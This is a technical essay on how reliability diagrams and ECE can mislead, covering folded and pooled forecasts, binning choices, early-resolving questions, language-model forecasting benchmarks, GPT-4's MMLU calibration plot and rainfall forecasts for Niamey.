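| 90–100% | 29 of 36 = 81% | 14 of 20 = 70% | 43 of 56 = 77% |

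In the first row, events that Claude considered slightly more likely than not happened only 35% of the time, while its equally tentative forecasts of "no" were right 67% of the time. Folding combines the two groups, and the result looks reasonable because Claude's average confidence was 56% and it was right 51% of the time. Over the whole table, folding lowers the ECE from 12.0 to 9.5 points.

The size of the error also differs between the two halves of the scale. Claude's 177 forecasts below 50% averaged 25%, and 28% of those events happened. Its 123 forecasts above 50% averaged 72%, but only 58% of the events happened. A folded diagram would show that Claude was overconfident, but not that about three quarters of the overconfidence came from events it expected to happen.

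Some of that asymmetry may come from the prompt. Claude gave a number of 50% or more with at least 14 of its "no" answers, and if it meant those as confidence in "no", they belong in the other half of the scale. Its 109 "yes" answers were right 63% of the time, so the shortfall is smaller than it appears from the 58%. Chance also matters with so few questions. The signed gap over all 300 forecasts is +3.9 points, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same numbers would often miss by 2 or 3 points in either direction.

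### Full-range results from 2023 and 2025

An early test found a more symmetric pattern. In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, dynomight (2023) gave GPT-4 the text of 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction market where anyone can post a question, and asked for the probability that each would resolve as true. The plot groups these probabilities, from 0 to 100%, into bins of five percentage points. Events that GPT-4 considered 20% likely happened about 35 to 40% of the time, and those it considered 80% likely happened about 60 to 75% of the time.

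Folding would have distorted the measured calibration little there, because the folded 20% forecasts would have been right 60 to 65% of the time, close to the results for the original 80% forecasts. Both halves of the scale show overconfidence. The data are rough, and the questions included "stonk" and "test question". Calibration also varied from good on sports to very poor on people's personal plans, so a different mix of topics could have changed the curve.

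Newer models had less trouble with unlikely events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site that collects probabilities instead of bets. Each model received summaries of news articles from before the outcome was known and made five forecasts per question. Plots covering the full range of probabilities show that the models were fairly well calibrated for events they gave less than a 10% chance and made their largest errors on events they considered likely. GPT-4.1's curve stayed close to the diagonal up to about 70% and then fell well below it. Qwen3-32B considered some events almost certain, but only half of them happened.

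If Lu had folded these forecasts, he would have pooled the well-calibrated low-probability forecasts with the poorly calibrated high-probability ones. The same model would then have looked better calibrated on a question set with many unlikely events.

Lu also told the models to write a scene, set on the day the question resolved, in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome. With this prompt, both Claude Sonnet models gave probabilities of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. The questions and news were unchanged, so the prompt must have caused the change in errors.

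Lu compares a median with an average when concluding that a group of experts far outperformed OpenAI's o3. The experts' Brier score of 0.0225 is the median over 157 questions, while o3's score of 0.1352 is an average over the 334 questions of the main set. The experts' average was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's. Because the experts answered only some of the questions, these averages don't show which forecaster was better.

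### Whether a model would say 1 − p for the opposite

Folding replaces a 20% forecast with an 80% forecast for the opposite outcome, but the model never made that second forecast and might have given a different number if asked. Forecasting systems usually query a model separately for each event. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that nothing in this procedure keeps related answers consistent, and that they usually contradict each other.

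In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured how consistently language models answer a question and its negation. They used 160 short texts that each carried exactly one of three labels, such as "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" for a pair of sentences. For each text, they asked in separate requests whether each label applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers. If s is the probability of yes to the first question and n the probability of yes to the second, a consistent model has s + n = 1. The absolute violation is the average of |s + n − 1|, and the signed violation is the average of s + n − 1.

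| System | Absolute violation | Signed violation | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.293 | −0.264 | 196 of 480 | 4 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probabilities | 0.122 | +0.054 | 10 of 480 | 47 of 480 |
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 1 of 480 | 31 of 480 |

Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. The first two rows come from the same language model. It tended to reject both a statement and its negation when Li and colleagues read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its first word, but it tended to accept both when they had it write probabilities out. A bias toward "yes" or "no" measured from token probabilities can therefore be the opposite of the bias that users see.

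Averaging the signed violations also hides part of the inconsistency, because positive and negative violations cancel. Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 105% on average, but the sums for individual pairs differed from 100% by an average of 12 percentage points.

Exactly one of three labels applied to each text, so the average probability should be one third for "the label is X" and two thirds for "the label is not X". Li and colleagues could therefore also check which wording produced the excess without using the correct answers. Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities exceeded these averages by 0.9 and 4.6 points respectively, so most of its excess came from the negated questions. Jev's came mainly from the positive ones. The questions were about texts rather than forecasts, and the language model ran without extended reasoning. The problem is not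 universal, since Li and colleagues cite a study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite were almost perfectly consistent.

*OptimismBench* brings the test closer to forecasting. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 scenarios about matters such as exams, projects and health, and asked 16 models for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of the corresponding bad one. Their measure is called skew:

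skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad)) = P(good) + P(bad) − 100

Fourteen models had a positive average skew, from +4.2 points for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a negative average skew, at −5.1 and −7.7. On 15 control items that stated the base rate, every model repeated it and the skew was zero, so the inconsistency appeared only when the models had to work out a probability themselves.

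A positive skew means that the model gives too much total probability to two opposite outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama interpret it as optimism, but if success and failure are equally likely, an optimist who gives success 80% and failure 20% has a skew of zero, because the two numbers add up to 100%. GPT-5.4-mini, with a skew of +13.1, averaged about 57% for the good outcomes and 56% for the bad ones. It seems to overrate whichever outcome the question names, which is the bias that could survive even if evaluators shuffled the labels before asking.

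This bias is the more damaging one for folding. A model with a skew of +10 that gives an event 35% would, on average, give its opposite 75%. Folding records 65% instead, so the folded diagram contains a forecast ten points lower than the model would have given.

The direction of the bias varies between models, so an evaluator cannot correct them all by subtracting the same amount. Cho and Koshiyama found that the training that turns models into chat assistants lowered the skew in all five Qwen models they tested and raised it in all four Llama models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise found strong biases towards "yes" in some models and towards "no" in others.

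### Questions that resolve early

The choice of questions can also make a model's forecasts appear wrong. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve "yes" at any time before then, but it usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. An evaluator who collects every question that has resolved so far will therefore include too many events that happened. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, calls this the surprisingly-early bias.

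Suppose a perfect forecaster gives a 40% chance to each of 200 events. The deadline has passed for 100 of them, and 40 of those happened. The other 100 have deadlines years away; 20 of them have already happened, and 80 are still open. An evaluator who counts only resolved questions finds that 60 of 120 resolved yes, a frequency of 50%, even though every 40% forecast was correct.

Lehmann simulated 100,000 events with random timing and deadlines, and a forecaster who knew the exact probability that each event would happen before its deadline. Lehmann then checked the resolved questions at ten successive moments. The forecasts looked too low every time except the last, when all the deadlines had passed.

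The effect also appears in real data. Among 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, Lehmann found 35 with deadlines after the data were collected. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, and they captured it in 2021. Including these 35 questions, 1.7% of the total, raised the observed frequency of yes at a given forecast by 1.47 points.

This bias can only make forecasts look too low. It cannot explain why events with high forecasts happen less often than predicted, and it may hide part of that error. It could, however, explain some of the error in low forecasts. Claude's 68 KalshiBench forecasts below 20% implied about seven events, and 13 happened. Nel selected questions by when they resolved rather than by their original deadlines, so the sample may include early resolutions. The same could be true of GPT-4's low forecasts on Manifold.

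Other features of a question set have the opposite effect. Lu notes that economic questions often come as separate yes-or-no questions about ranges, such as inflation below 2%, between 2% and 3%, and above 3%. At most one of these can resolve yes, so a model that gives each a 50% chance will heavily overpredict yes. In KalshiBench, 12.5% of the financial questions resolved yes but 60% of those about companies did, so a model that ignored such differences would seem to lean towards yes on financial questions and towards no on company questions.

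### Separating the model from the questions

The simple remedy for early resolution is to keep only questions whose original deadline has passed. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend essentially the same rule, that evaluators should be able to verify every possible answer by the time of the test. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier benchmark and at least 10% in another had resolved early. They also warn that a model can use the fact that it is being tested in 2025 to infer that a question about 2036 must already have resolved, and can guess the answer from that alone.

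In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three older models. All three overpredicted yes, with signed gaps of +11.8 points for GPT-4o, +7.1 for Claude Sonnet and +14.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Human forecasters' calibration curve on the same questions stayed close to the diagonal. If the questions alone had caused this overprediction, the humans' forecasts should have looked too high as well.

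The human forecasters are an imperfect control because they could follow the news while the questions were open. A forecaster who already knows most of the outcomes will stay near the diagonal of a calibration plot on almost any set of questions. Some models may also have seen answers in training, since all three were confidently right on 27% of the questions, but that would tend to shrink the lean rather than create it.

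Correlated errors between models are weaker evidence of shared biases, because each error is a forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always say 40% would have perfectly correlated errors even if 40% of the events happened. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors and interpreted it as a sign of shared biases.

Asking each question in both forms separates the causes more cleanly. Let s̄ be the mean probability of yes on the original questions, n̄ the mean on their negations and o the base rate of the original events. The two signed gaps are

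gap on the originals = s̄ − o

gap on the negations = n̄ − (1 − o)

The two gaps sum to s̄ + n̄ − 1, the signed violation that Li and colleagues measured. The base rate cancels, so the sum does not depend on how the questions resolved. Half of the sum is the model's average lean towards whatever statement it is asked about. Half of the difference between the gaps is its lean towards the original events, and this does depend on which questions the evaluator included.

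Suppose 40 of 100 events happen, and a model's average probability is 50% on the original questions and 60% on their negations. These averages exceed the actual frequencies, 40% and 60%, by 10 and 0 percentage points. Half the sum of these gaps, 5 points, is the model's bias towards whichever statement it is asked about. Half their difference is also 5 points, which means that the model assigns the events too high a probability or that the set contains unusually few events that happened. Only this second part needs a comparison with human forecasters or a better sample of questions.

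In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined results from original and flipped questions about whether scientific advances would happen, to correct accuracy for a bias towards either answer. None of their six models exceeded 53%, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Combining the two versions prevents a model from scoring higher merely by favouring one answer but, as with mirroring, the combined figure does not show which answer the model favoured, so the evaluator has to report the versions separately to show this.

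## GPT-4's multiple-choice plot, where every option counts as a forecast

A language model answering a multiple-choice question can assign a probability to every option. An evaluator who pools all these probabilities in one reliability diagram is in effect mirroring the forecasts, but with more than two outcomes. The calibration plot in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does this. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but researchers still cite the plot as evidence that post-training damages calibration.

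### What OpenAI plotted

The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question. OpenAI recorded the probability that GPT-4 assigned to each of the letters A, B, C and D. The plot is based on these token probabilities, not on the confidence GPT-4 would have stated if asked.

The horizontal axis, labelled "P(answer)", shows the probabilities of all four options, grouped into bins. The vertical axis, "P(correct)", shows the share of options in each bin that were correct. If GPT-4 gave the four options 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, that question contributed four forecasts, one of which came true.

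The plot has two versions. The ECE is 0.007 for the pre-trained model, which had only learned to predict text, and 0.074 for the model after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had already reported a similar change in Anthropic's models. Those trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but flattening their probabilities with the same adjustment on all three tests largely fixed the problem. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, extended OpenAI's analysis to newer open-weight models from five providers. Training models to follow instructions raised the ECE in most families, and many of the resulting models put nearly all their probability on one letter. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and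 Magistral did the same, while the probabilities of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed spread out.

### Why the averages always agree

Suppose there are N questions with k options each, and let pᵢⱼ be the probability of option j on question i. The probabilities for each question sum to 1, so

mean forecast = (1/Nk) × Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ = N/(Nk) = 1/k

Exactly one option per question is correct, so the mean outcome across N questions with k options each is also N/(Nk) = 1/k. With four options, mean confidence and the mean outcome are both 25%, whatever probabilities the model assigns. A model that always put 100% on a wrong option would still have a signed gap of zero.

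GPT-4's mean forecast is exactly 25% only if the probabilities of the four letters sum to 1. Raw token probabilities can sum to less, because a model can also put some probability on starting its reply with another word. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore distinguishes the raw probability of a letter from its share of the probability given to all valid letters. OpenAI does not mention rescaling the probabilities this way in the plot's caption. Without rescaling, GPT-4's mean forecast would have been slightly below 25%.

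### How ten points of overconfidence become five

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. It always gives its top option a probability of 90%, and that option is right 80% of the time. It splits the remaining 10% evenly, so each of the other three options gets about 3.3%. If the evaluator scores only the top answers, the ECE is 0.10.

Pooling turns the 100 questions into 400 forecasts.

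| Forecast | Number | Correct | Observed frequency | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | +10 |
| 3.3% | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | −3.3 |

pooled ECE = (100 × 10 + 300 × 3.33) / 400 = 5 points

The ECE has halved, but the model is exactly as overconfident as before. The pooled diagram also makes one fault look like two, with high forecasts that are too high and low forecasts that are too low. The 20 correct options among the low forecasts come from the 20 questions on which the top answer was wrong.

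*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023), which tested GPT-4 on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, reports this pattern, with the model slightly overconfident at high confidence and slightly underconfident at low and medium confidence. Overconfidence in the top answers could produce both results by itself. The paper's measure of confidence in an option, the share of repeated attempts that chose it, may also have contributed. In the paper's worked example, an attempt that reached none of the options still counts in the denominator. On questions with one correct option, such attempts make the confidences sum to less than 100%, which looks like underconfidence.

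The halving follows from a general rule. Suppose top-answer scoring puts n_b questions in bin b, with mean confidence f_b and accuracy a_b. Then

top-answer ECE = Σ n_b |f_b − a_b| / N

Pooling divides by kN forecasts instead of N, so the top answers now contribute only 1/k of this. The other options on the same questions have a total probability of n_b(1 − f_b), and n_b(1 − a_b) of them are correct. Their total error is therefore as large as that of the top answers but has the opposite sign. If none of it cancels, they contribute another 1/k:

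pooled ECE = (2/k) × top-answer ECE

With two options the ratio is 1, so mirroring gives the same ECE as folding. With four options it is 1/2, and with ten it is 1/5, so a model that is 10 points overconfident on a ten-option test would have a pooled ECE of 2 points.

The rule is exact under three conditions:

- The probabilities for each question sum to 1, and exactly one option is correct.
- No bin contains both top answers and other options.
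- All the bins of top answers err in one direction, and all the bins of other options err in the opposite direction.

The leftover probability may not be spread evenly. When the second or third condition fails, the pooled ECE can be much smaller or larger than the rule gives. The next table uses ten equal-width bins and a hypothetical model that gives the same four probabilities on every question, though not always to the same letters.

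| Probabilities of the four options | How often each is correct | Top-answer ECE | Pooled ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 3.3%, 3.3%, 3.3% | 80%, 6.7%, 6.7%, 6.7% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 46%, 42%, 6%, 6% | 36%, 52%, 6%, 6% | 10 points | 0 |
| 60%, 30%, 5%, 5% | 60%, 10%, 15%, 15% | 0 | 10 points |

In the second row, the top answer and the runner-up share the bin from 40% to 50%, so their errors cancel. In the third row, the model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers but greatly overrates the runner-up, and this error shows up only when the options are pooled.

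If GPT-4's results met the conditions and OpenAI computed the ECE from the plotted bins, the top-answer ECE would have been about 0.014 before post-training and 0.148 afterwards. It is uncertain whether OpenAI used the plotted bins, because the caption gives no formula and Kadavath and colleagues had plotted one set of forecasts and computed the ECE from another. Either way, the ECE rose about tenfold.

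### Scoring the top answer or each option separately

The two main alternatives to pooling are to score only the top answer, as Guo and colleagues did, and to score each class separately. On a four-option exam, class-by-class scoring means drawing a calibration curve for each letter, then averaging the curves' errors. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, ranks top-answer calibration as the weakest requirement, class-by-class calibration as stronger, and joint calibration of all the classes as the strongest. Joint calibration is hard to test directly because even a model that used only multiples of 10% could distribute its probability over four options in 286 ways, and each distribution would need enough questions to check it.

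Top-answer scoring keeps the signed gap, so it shows directly whether a model is overconfident, but it ignores the probabilities of the other options. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that a doctor may care a great deal about the second or third most likely disease. Top-answer scoring also combines the classes, so overconfidence when a model chooses A could cancel out underconfidence when it chooses D, hiding both errors.

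Class-by-class scoring can reveal such differences. Kadavath and colleagues replaced option D in MMLU with "none of the above" and plotted the calibration of D alone. Calibration became much worse, and even their largest model was strongly biased against choosing D. Showing the model 20 example questions first did not improve its performance. A pooled plot would have mixed these forecasts with those for A, B and C.

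But class-by-class scoring also shrinks measured overconfidence. If a model treats the letters alike and the correct answers are evenly distributed among them, each letter's curve matches the pooled one, apart from random variation, so the 2/k rule applies again. On the same bins, the pooled ECE cannot exceed the class-by-class ECE, because pooling lets errors for different letters cancel.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for four models on 2,000 questions. It compares the original preference-trained models with versions corrected in four ways, two of which appear in the table below. Temperature scaling adjusts all the probabilities with a single parameter, while calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the model further on similar questions.

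| Model | Original, top answer | Original, by class | Temperature scaling, top answer | Temperature scaling, by class | Fine-tuning, top answer | Fine-tuning, by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.095 | 0.113 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.058 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.098 | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.058 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.087 | 0.067 | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.071 |

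For the original models, the class-by-class ECE is between 45% and 69% of the top-answer ECE, and for Llama and Mistral it is close to the predicted half. After fine-tuning, it is larger than the top-answer ECE in all four models. Some of this difference may be chance, since class-by-class scoring spreads the forecasts over more bins, but it suggests that errors remained in the other options or in how the models treated particular letters. Xiao and colleagues conclude that this fine-tuning method calibrates better than temperature scaling. For every model in the table, their top-answer figures support this conclusion, but temperature scaling has the lower class-by-class ECE.

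Nixon and colleagues found a similar conflict on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They corrected a classifier by replacing each of its probabilities with the accuracy observed in that probability's bin on separate data. This cut the ordinary ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but a version of ECE that treated each class separately fell by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181.

Nixon and colleagues note that when there are many classes, most of a classifier's probabilities are tiny and can dominate pooled and class-by-class calibration scores. They suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 1% or 0.1%. Even in the four-option example above, three quarters of the pooled forecasts are 3.3%, so if each of ten bins held the same number of forecasts, seven would contain only 3.3% forecasts.

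When each option is asked about in a separate prompt, the model's probabilities no longer have a fixed average. Kadavath and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false ones, using the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer from each. Half of the proposed answers were therefore correct, but the model's probabilities of "true" didn't have to average 50%, so a general lean towards "true" would have been visible. Their largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

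### Which method evaluations use

Kadavath and colleagues' calibration charts pool the probabilities of all the options, correct and incorrect, in ten equal-count bins. The ECE in the same paper uses only the top answer to each question, so it cannot be read off the charts. Kadavath and colleagues describe using only the top answer as the usual convention, and note that it gives a larger ECE than pooling would.

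Other evaluations mostly score only the chosen answer. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) did so in the same month as OpenAI's report. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) computes the ECE from the probability of the chosen label, using 15 bins. *I-CALM* (2026) also uses only the chosen option, whether it measures confidence by the token probability or by the probability the model states. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) focuses on the top answer but also gives theoretical results for full calibration.

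When models state their confidence, they often give only one forecast per question, so there are no forecasts for the other options to pool with it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. For each question, the model gave one letter and a whole number from 1 to 100 for the probability that the letter was correct.

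A top-answer ECE is therefore not directly comparable with a pooled one. A new model with a top-answer ECE of 0.10 on MMLU would seem worse calibrated than the post-trained GPT-4, at 0.074. But if GPT-4's figure is pooled and the 2/k rule holds, the new model's comparable ECE is 0.05, so it is better calibrated than GPT-4.

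## Rainfall forecasts for Niamey drawn with nine, ten and eleven bins

The choice of bins can change the result even when everyone agrees on which forecasts to count. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) drew three reliability diagrams from the same rain forecasts and outcomes for Niamey, the capital of Niger, using nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins. The diagrams looked drastically different. With ten bins, the curve spiked sharply at a forecast of about 25%, as if rain were far more common after those forecasts than the forecaster expected.

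The set has one forecast for each of the 92 days from July to September 2016. (*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives the number as 86, but the data set that accompanies the software has 92 rows.) The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its weather model many times with small variations, and the share of runs with rain is the raw probability of rain. A statistical correction called EMOS produced the forecasts in the three diagrams.

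Changing the number of bins moves their edges. A forecast of 29% falls in the 22% to 33% bin if there are nine bins, the 20% to 30% bin if there are ten, and the 27% to 36% bin if there are eleven. With 92 forecasts, ten bins hold an average of about nine each, and some hold far fewer. If three of the four days in a bin were wet, its point is plotted at 75%. If a small shift in the bin's edge then adds two dry days, the point drops to 50%. Dimitriadis and colleagues attribute the spike to such sparse bins.

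Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the diagrams remain unstable with equal-count bins, typically because several forecasts with the same value sit at a bin edge, and that this can happen even in large data sets. In *Calibrate*, Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) show a classifier that seems well calibrated with equal-count bins but poorly calibrated between 50% and 90% with equal-width bins. They trace the common use of ten bins to a table of rain forecasts that the meteorologist Hallenbeck published in 1920.

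### Opposite errors in the same bin

Bins with few forecasts give noisy estimates, but wide bins can hide errors even when they hold many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a probability of 82% and another 100 a probability of 88%.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 100 | 72 | 72% | +10 |
| 88% | 100 | 98 | 98% | −10 |
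| Both in one bin (mean 85%) | 200 | 170 | 85% | 0 |

Every forecast is ten points off, but a bin from 80% to 90% combines the two forecast values, so their errors cancel and the forecaster's point falls exactly on the diagonal. Combining them reduces the ECE from 10 points to zero.

Nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins all put the 82% and 88% forecasts in the same bin, which hides the error. The error is visible with seven or eight bins, even though they are wider, because an edge happens to fall between the two forecasts.

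Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, for any set of bins, a model whose forecasts vary continuously can have a binned error of zero even when its true RMS calibration error is at least 49 points. In their example, half of the forecasts in each bin are far too low and the other half far too high, so the errors cancel. Xenopoulos and colleagues write that milder cancellation is common in practice.

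### Merging bins cannot raise the ECE

Let bins A and B hold n_A and n_B forecasts, with signed gaps g_A and g_B. The gap of the merged bin is the weighted average of the two:

g = (n_A g_A + n_B g_B) / (n_A + n_B)

Before the division by the total number of forecasts, the merged bin contributes |n_A g_A + n_B g_B| to the ECE. As with folding, the triangle inequality limits this:

|n_A g_A + n_B g_B| ≤ n_A |g_A| + n_B |g_B|

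The right-hand side is the sum of the two bins' separate contributions. The sides are equal if both gaps have the same sign, and otherwise merging lowers the ECE. In the example, the left side is |1,000 − 1,000| = 0 and the right side is 2,000. Merging cannot raise the RMS calibration error either, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

Any set of bins can be built by starting with one bin per distinct forecast value and merging. If the observed frequencies contained no sampling noise, the binned ECE would therefore never exceed the true ECE. Adding edges while keeping the old ones would bring it closer to the true value or leave it unchanged. Going from seven bins to ten doesn't guarantee this, because it also moves the old edges.

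With real data, merging bins still cannot raise the measured ECE. However, the finest bins no longer give the correct value, because chance gaps between forecast and observed frequency in small bins inflate the measured ECE.

Kumar and colleagues tested how much calibration error is missed with a standard number of bins. They took an image classifier that was right 64.3% of the time on ImageNet, adjusted its confidence with a smooth curve fitted to 20,000 images, and measured its RMS calibration error on 25,000 others. The error was about 2 points with 15 equal-count bins and larger with finer bins, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin figure. However, smaller bins also increase the gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance, so some of the increase may not be error that the wide bins had hidden.

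### Plotting at the middle of the bin

Some diagrams place each point at the midpoint of its bin instead of at the mean forecast. In *Probability Verification*, NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, describes bins ten percentage points wide, with midpoints of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. It expects perfectly reliable forecasts to fall on the diagonal, but that is true only if the forecasts in each bin average to its midpoint.

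Write m for the midpoint, f for the mean forecast in the bin and o for the observed frequency. The plotted gap is

m − o = (m − f) + (f − o)

The second term is the real gap, and the first is an artefact that can reach half the width of the bin.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 500 days a 2% chance of rain, of which 10 are wet, and another 500 days a 98% chance, of which 490 are wet. A ten-bin diagram that plots each bin at its midpoint puts these forecasts at 5% and 95%, so the forecaster looks underconfident, 3 points too high at the bottom and 3 points too low at the top. With only two bins, the midpoints are 25% and 75%, and each point is 23 points from the diagonal. Merging bins can therefore raise the measured error when the diagram uses midpoints instead of mean forecasts. Midpoints can also hide miscalibration, because forecasts of 81% that come true 85% of the time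 look perfect when plotted at 85%.

Some weather researchers now choose bin edges and plot points more carefully. Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, evaluated a machine-learning system called StormScope on 929 sets of forecasts. They sorted the probabilities into 101 narrow bins, then merged these into a few bins with roughly equal counts. Most of the probabilities were close to zero, so equal counts alone would have produced one very wide bin at the top of the scale. To prevent this, they limited each bin to a width of ten percentage points. They plotted each point at its bin's mean forecast, noting that the mean can differ substantially from the midpoint when bins have unequal widths.

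### Pooling until the frequencies never fall

Dimitriadis and colleagues determine the bins from the data. Their method, CORP, is named for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible" and "pool-adjacent-violators", the algorithm it uses. It assumes only that events with higher forecasts are at least as likely to happen as events with lower ones. Fitting a curve under this assumption is called isotonic regression.

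The algorithm sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and groups equal values together. Wherever a group has a higher observed frequency than the group above it, the algorithm merges the two and recalculates their frequency. The merged group can then be out of order with a neighbour, so the algorithm keeps merging until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise.

The following table runs it on six days. Rain is 100% and no rain is 0%.

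| Forecast | 10% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first merger | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| After the second merger | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

The first conflict is between the wet day forecast at 30% and the dry day forecast at 40%. Merging them gives an observed frequency of 50%, which is still above the 0% for the dry day forecast at 50%. Merging that day too gives one wet day in three. The frequencies now rise from 0% to 33% to 100%, so the algorithm stops.

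The calibration curve plots the last row against the first, with straight lines between the points. A flat stretch, such as the one from 30% to 50%, works as a bin whose edges come from the data. Two evaluators with the same forecasts will always get the same curve.

For Niamey, the curve for the raw forecasts, produced before the EMOS correction, pools them into wide ranges. When between 9 and 20 of the model's 52 runs had rain, a forecast of 17% to 38%, it rained 12.5% of the time. When between 21 and 42 runs had rain, a forecast of 40% to 81%, it rained 48.1% of the time. Pooling therefore gives a raw forecast of 81% the same observed frequency as one of 40%.

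The pooled frequencies give the lowest Brier score on the data of any relabelling that doesn't reverse the order of the forecasts, and the same is true of any other proper score. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the CORP curve was also closer to the true curve than curves from 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins, or from equal-count bins whose number grew with the data. When the true curve was nearly flat, though, a very small number of bins did slightly better.

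The method still needs plenty of data. Halving the curve's typical error takes about eight times as many forecasts if they can take any value, and four times as many if they can take only a few distinct values. Using a fixed number of bins is worse, because the curve generally stays wrong however much data the evaluator collects.

### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

The pooled frequencies also split the Brier score into three parts. Let S be the Brier score of the original forecasts, S_C the score after replacing each forecast with its pooled frequency, and S_R the score of a constant forecast equal to the base rate.

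- Miscalibration, MCB = S − S_C, is the improvement from relabelling the forecasts.
- Discrimination, DSC = S_R − S_C, is the advantage of the relabelled forecasts over the constant one.
- Uncertainty, UNC = S_R, measures how hard the events are to predict and does not depend on the forecaster.

Together they give

S = MCB − DSC + UNC

The six forecasts in the example have a Brier score of 0.160. The pooled frequencies score 0.111 and a constant 50% scores 0.250, so MCB is 0.049, DSC is 0.139 and UNC is 0.250.

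Without the rule against falling frequencies, each of the six forecasts would be its own group with a frequency of 0% or 100%, and relabelling would produce a perfect score. MCB would then equal the whole Brier score and DSC would equal UNC, whatever the quality of the forecasts. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that this happens to any unbinned decomposition when all the forecasts differ.

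Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four kinds of forecast for the same 92 days in Niamey.

| Forecast | Brier score | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Weather model with EMOS correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The raw model had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of the base rate, which would have scored 0.244. It did distinguish wet days from dry ones, but its miscalibration raised the score by more than this discrimination lowered it. The EMOS correction removed most of the miscalibration and some of the discrimination. The corrected forecasts and the statistical model were about equally well calibrated, so nearly all of the difference between their Brier scores came from discrimination and would not appear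 in a comparison of calibration alone.

MCB measures only the error that relabelling can remove. Hamill (2026), in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities*, tested a simple method that combines six hourly rain forecasts as if the hours were independent. When it gave a 90% chance of at least 0.25 mm of rain, that much fell only about 77% of the time. Relabelling would change those forecasts to about 77% and leave few higher ones. Hamill instead trained a neural network on how the hours relate to one another. The network still gave some periods a 90% chance, and about 90% of those were wet.

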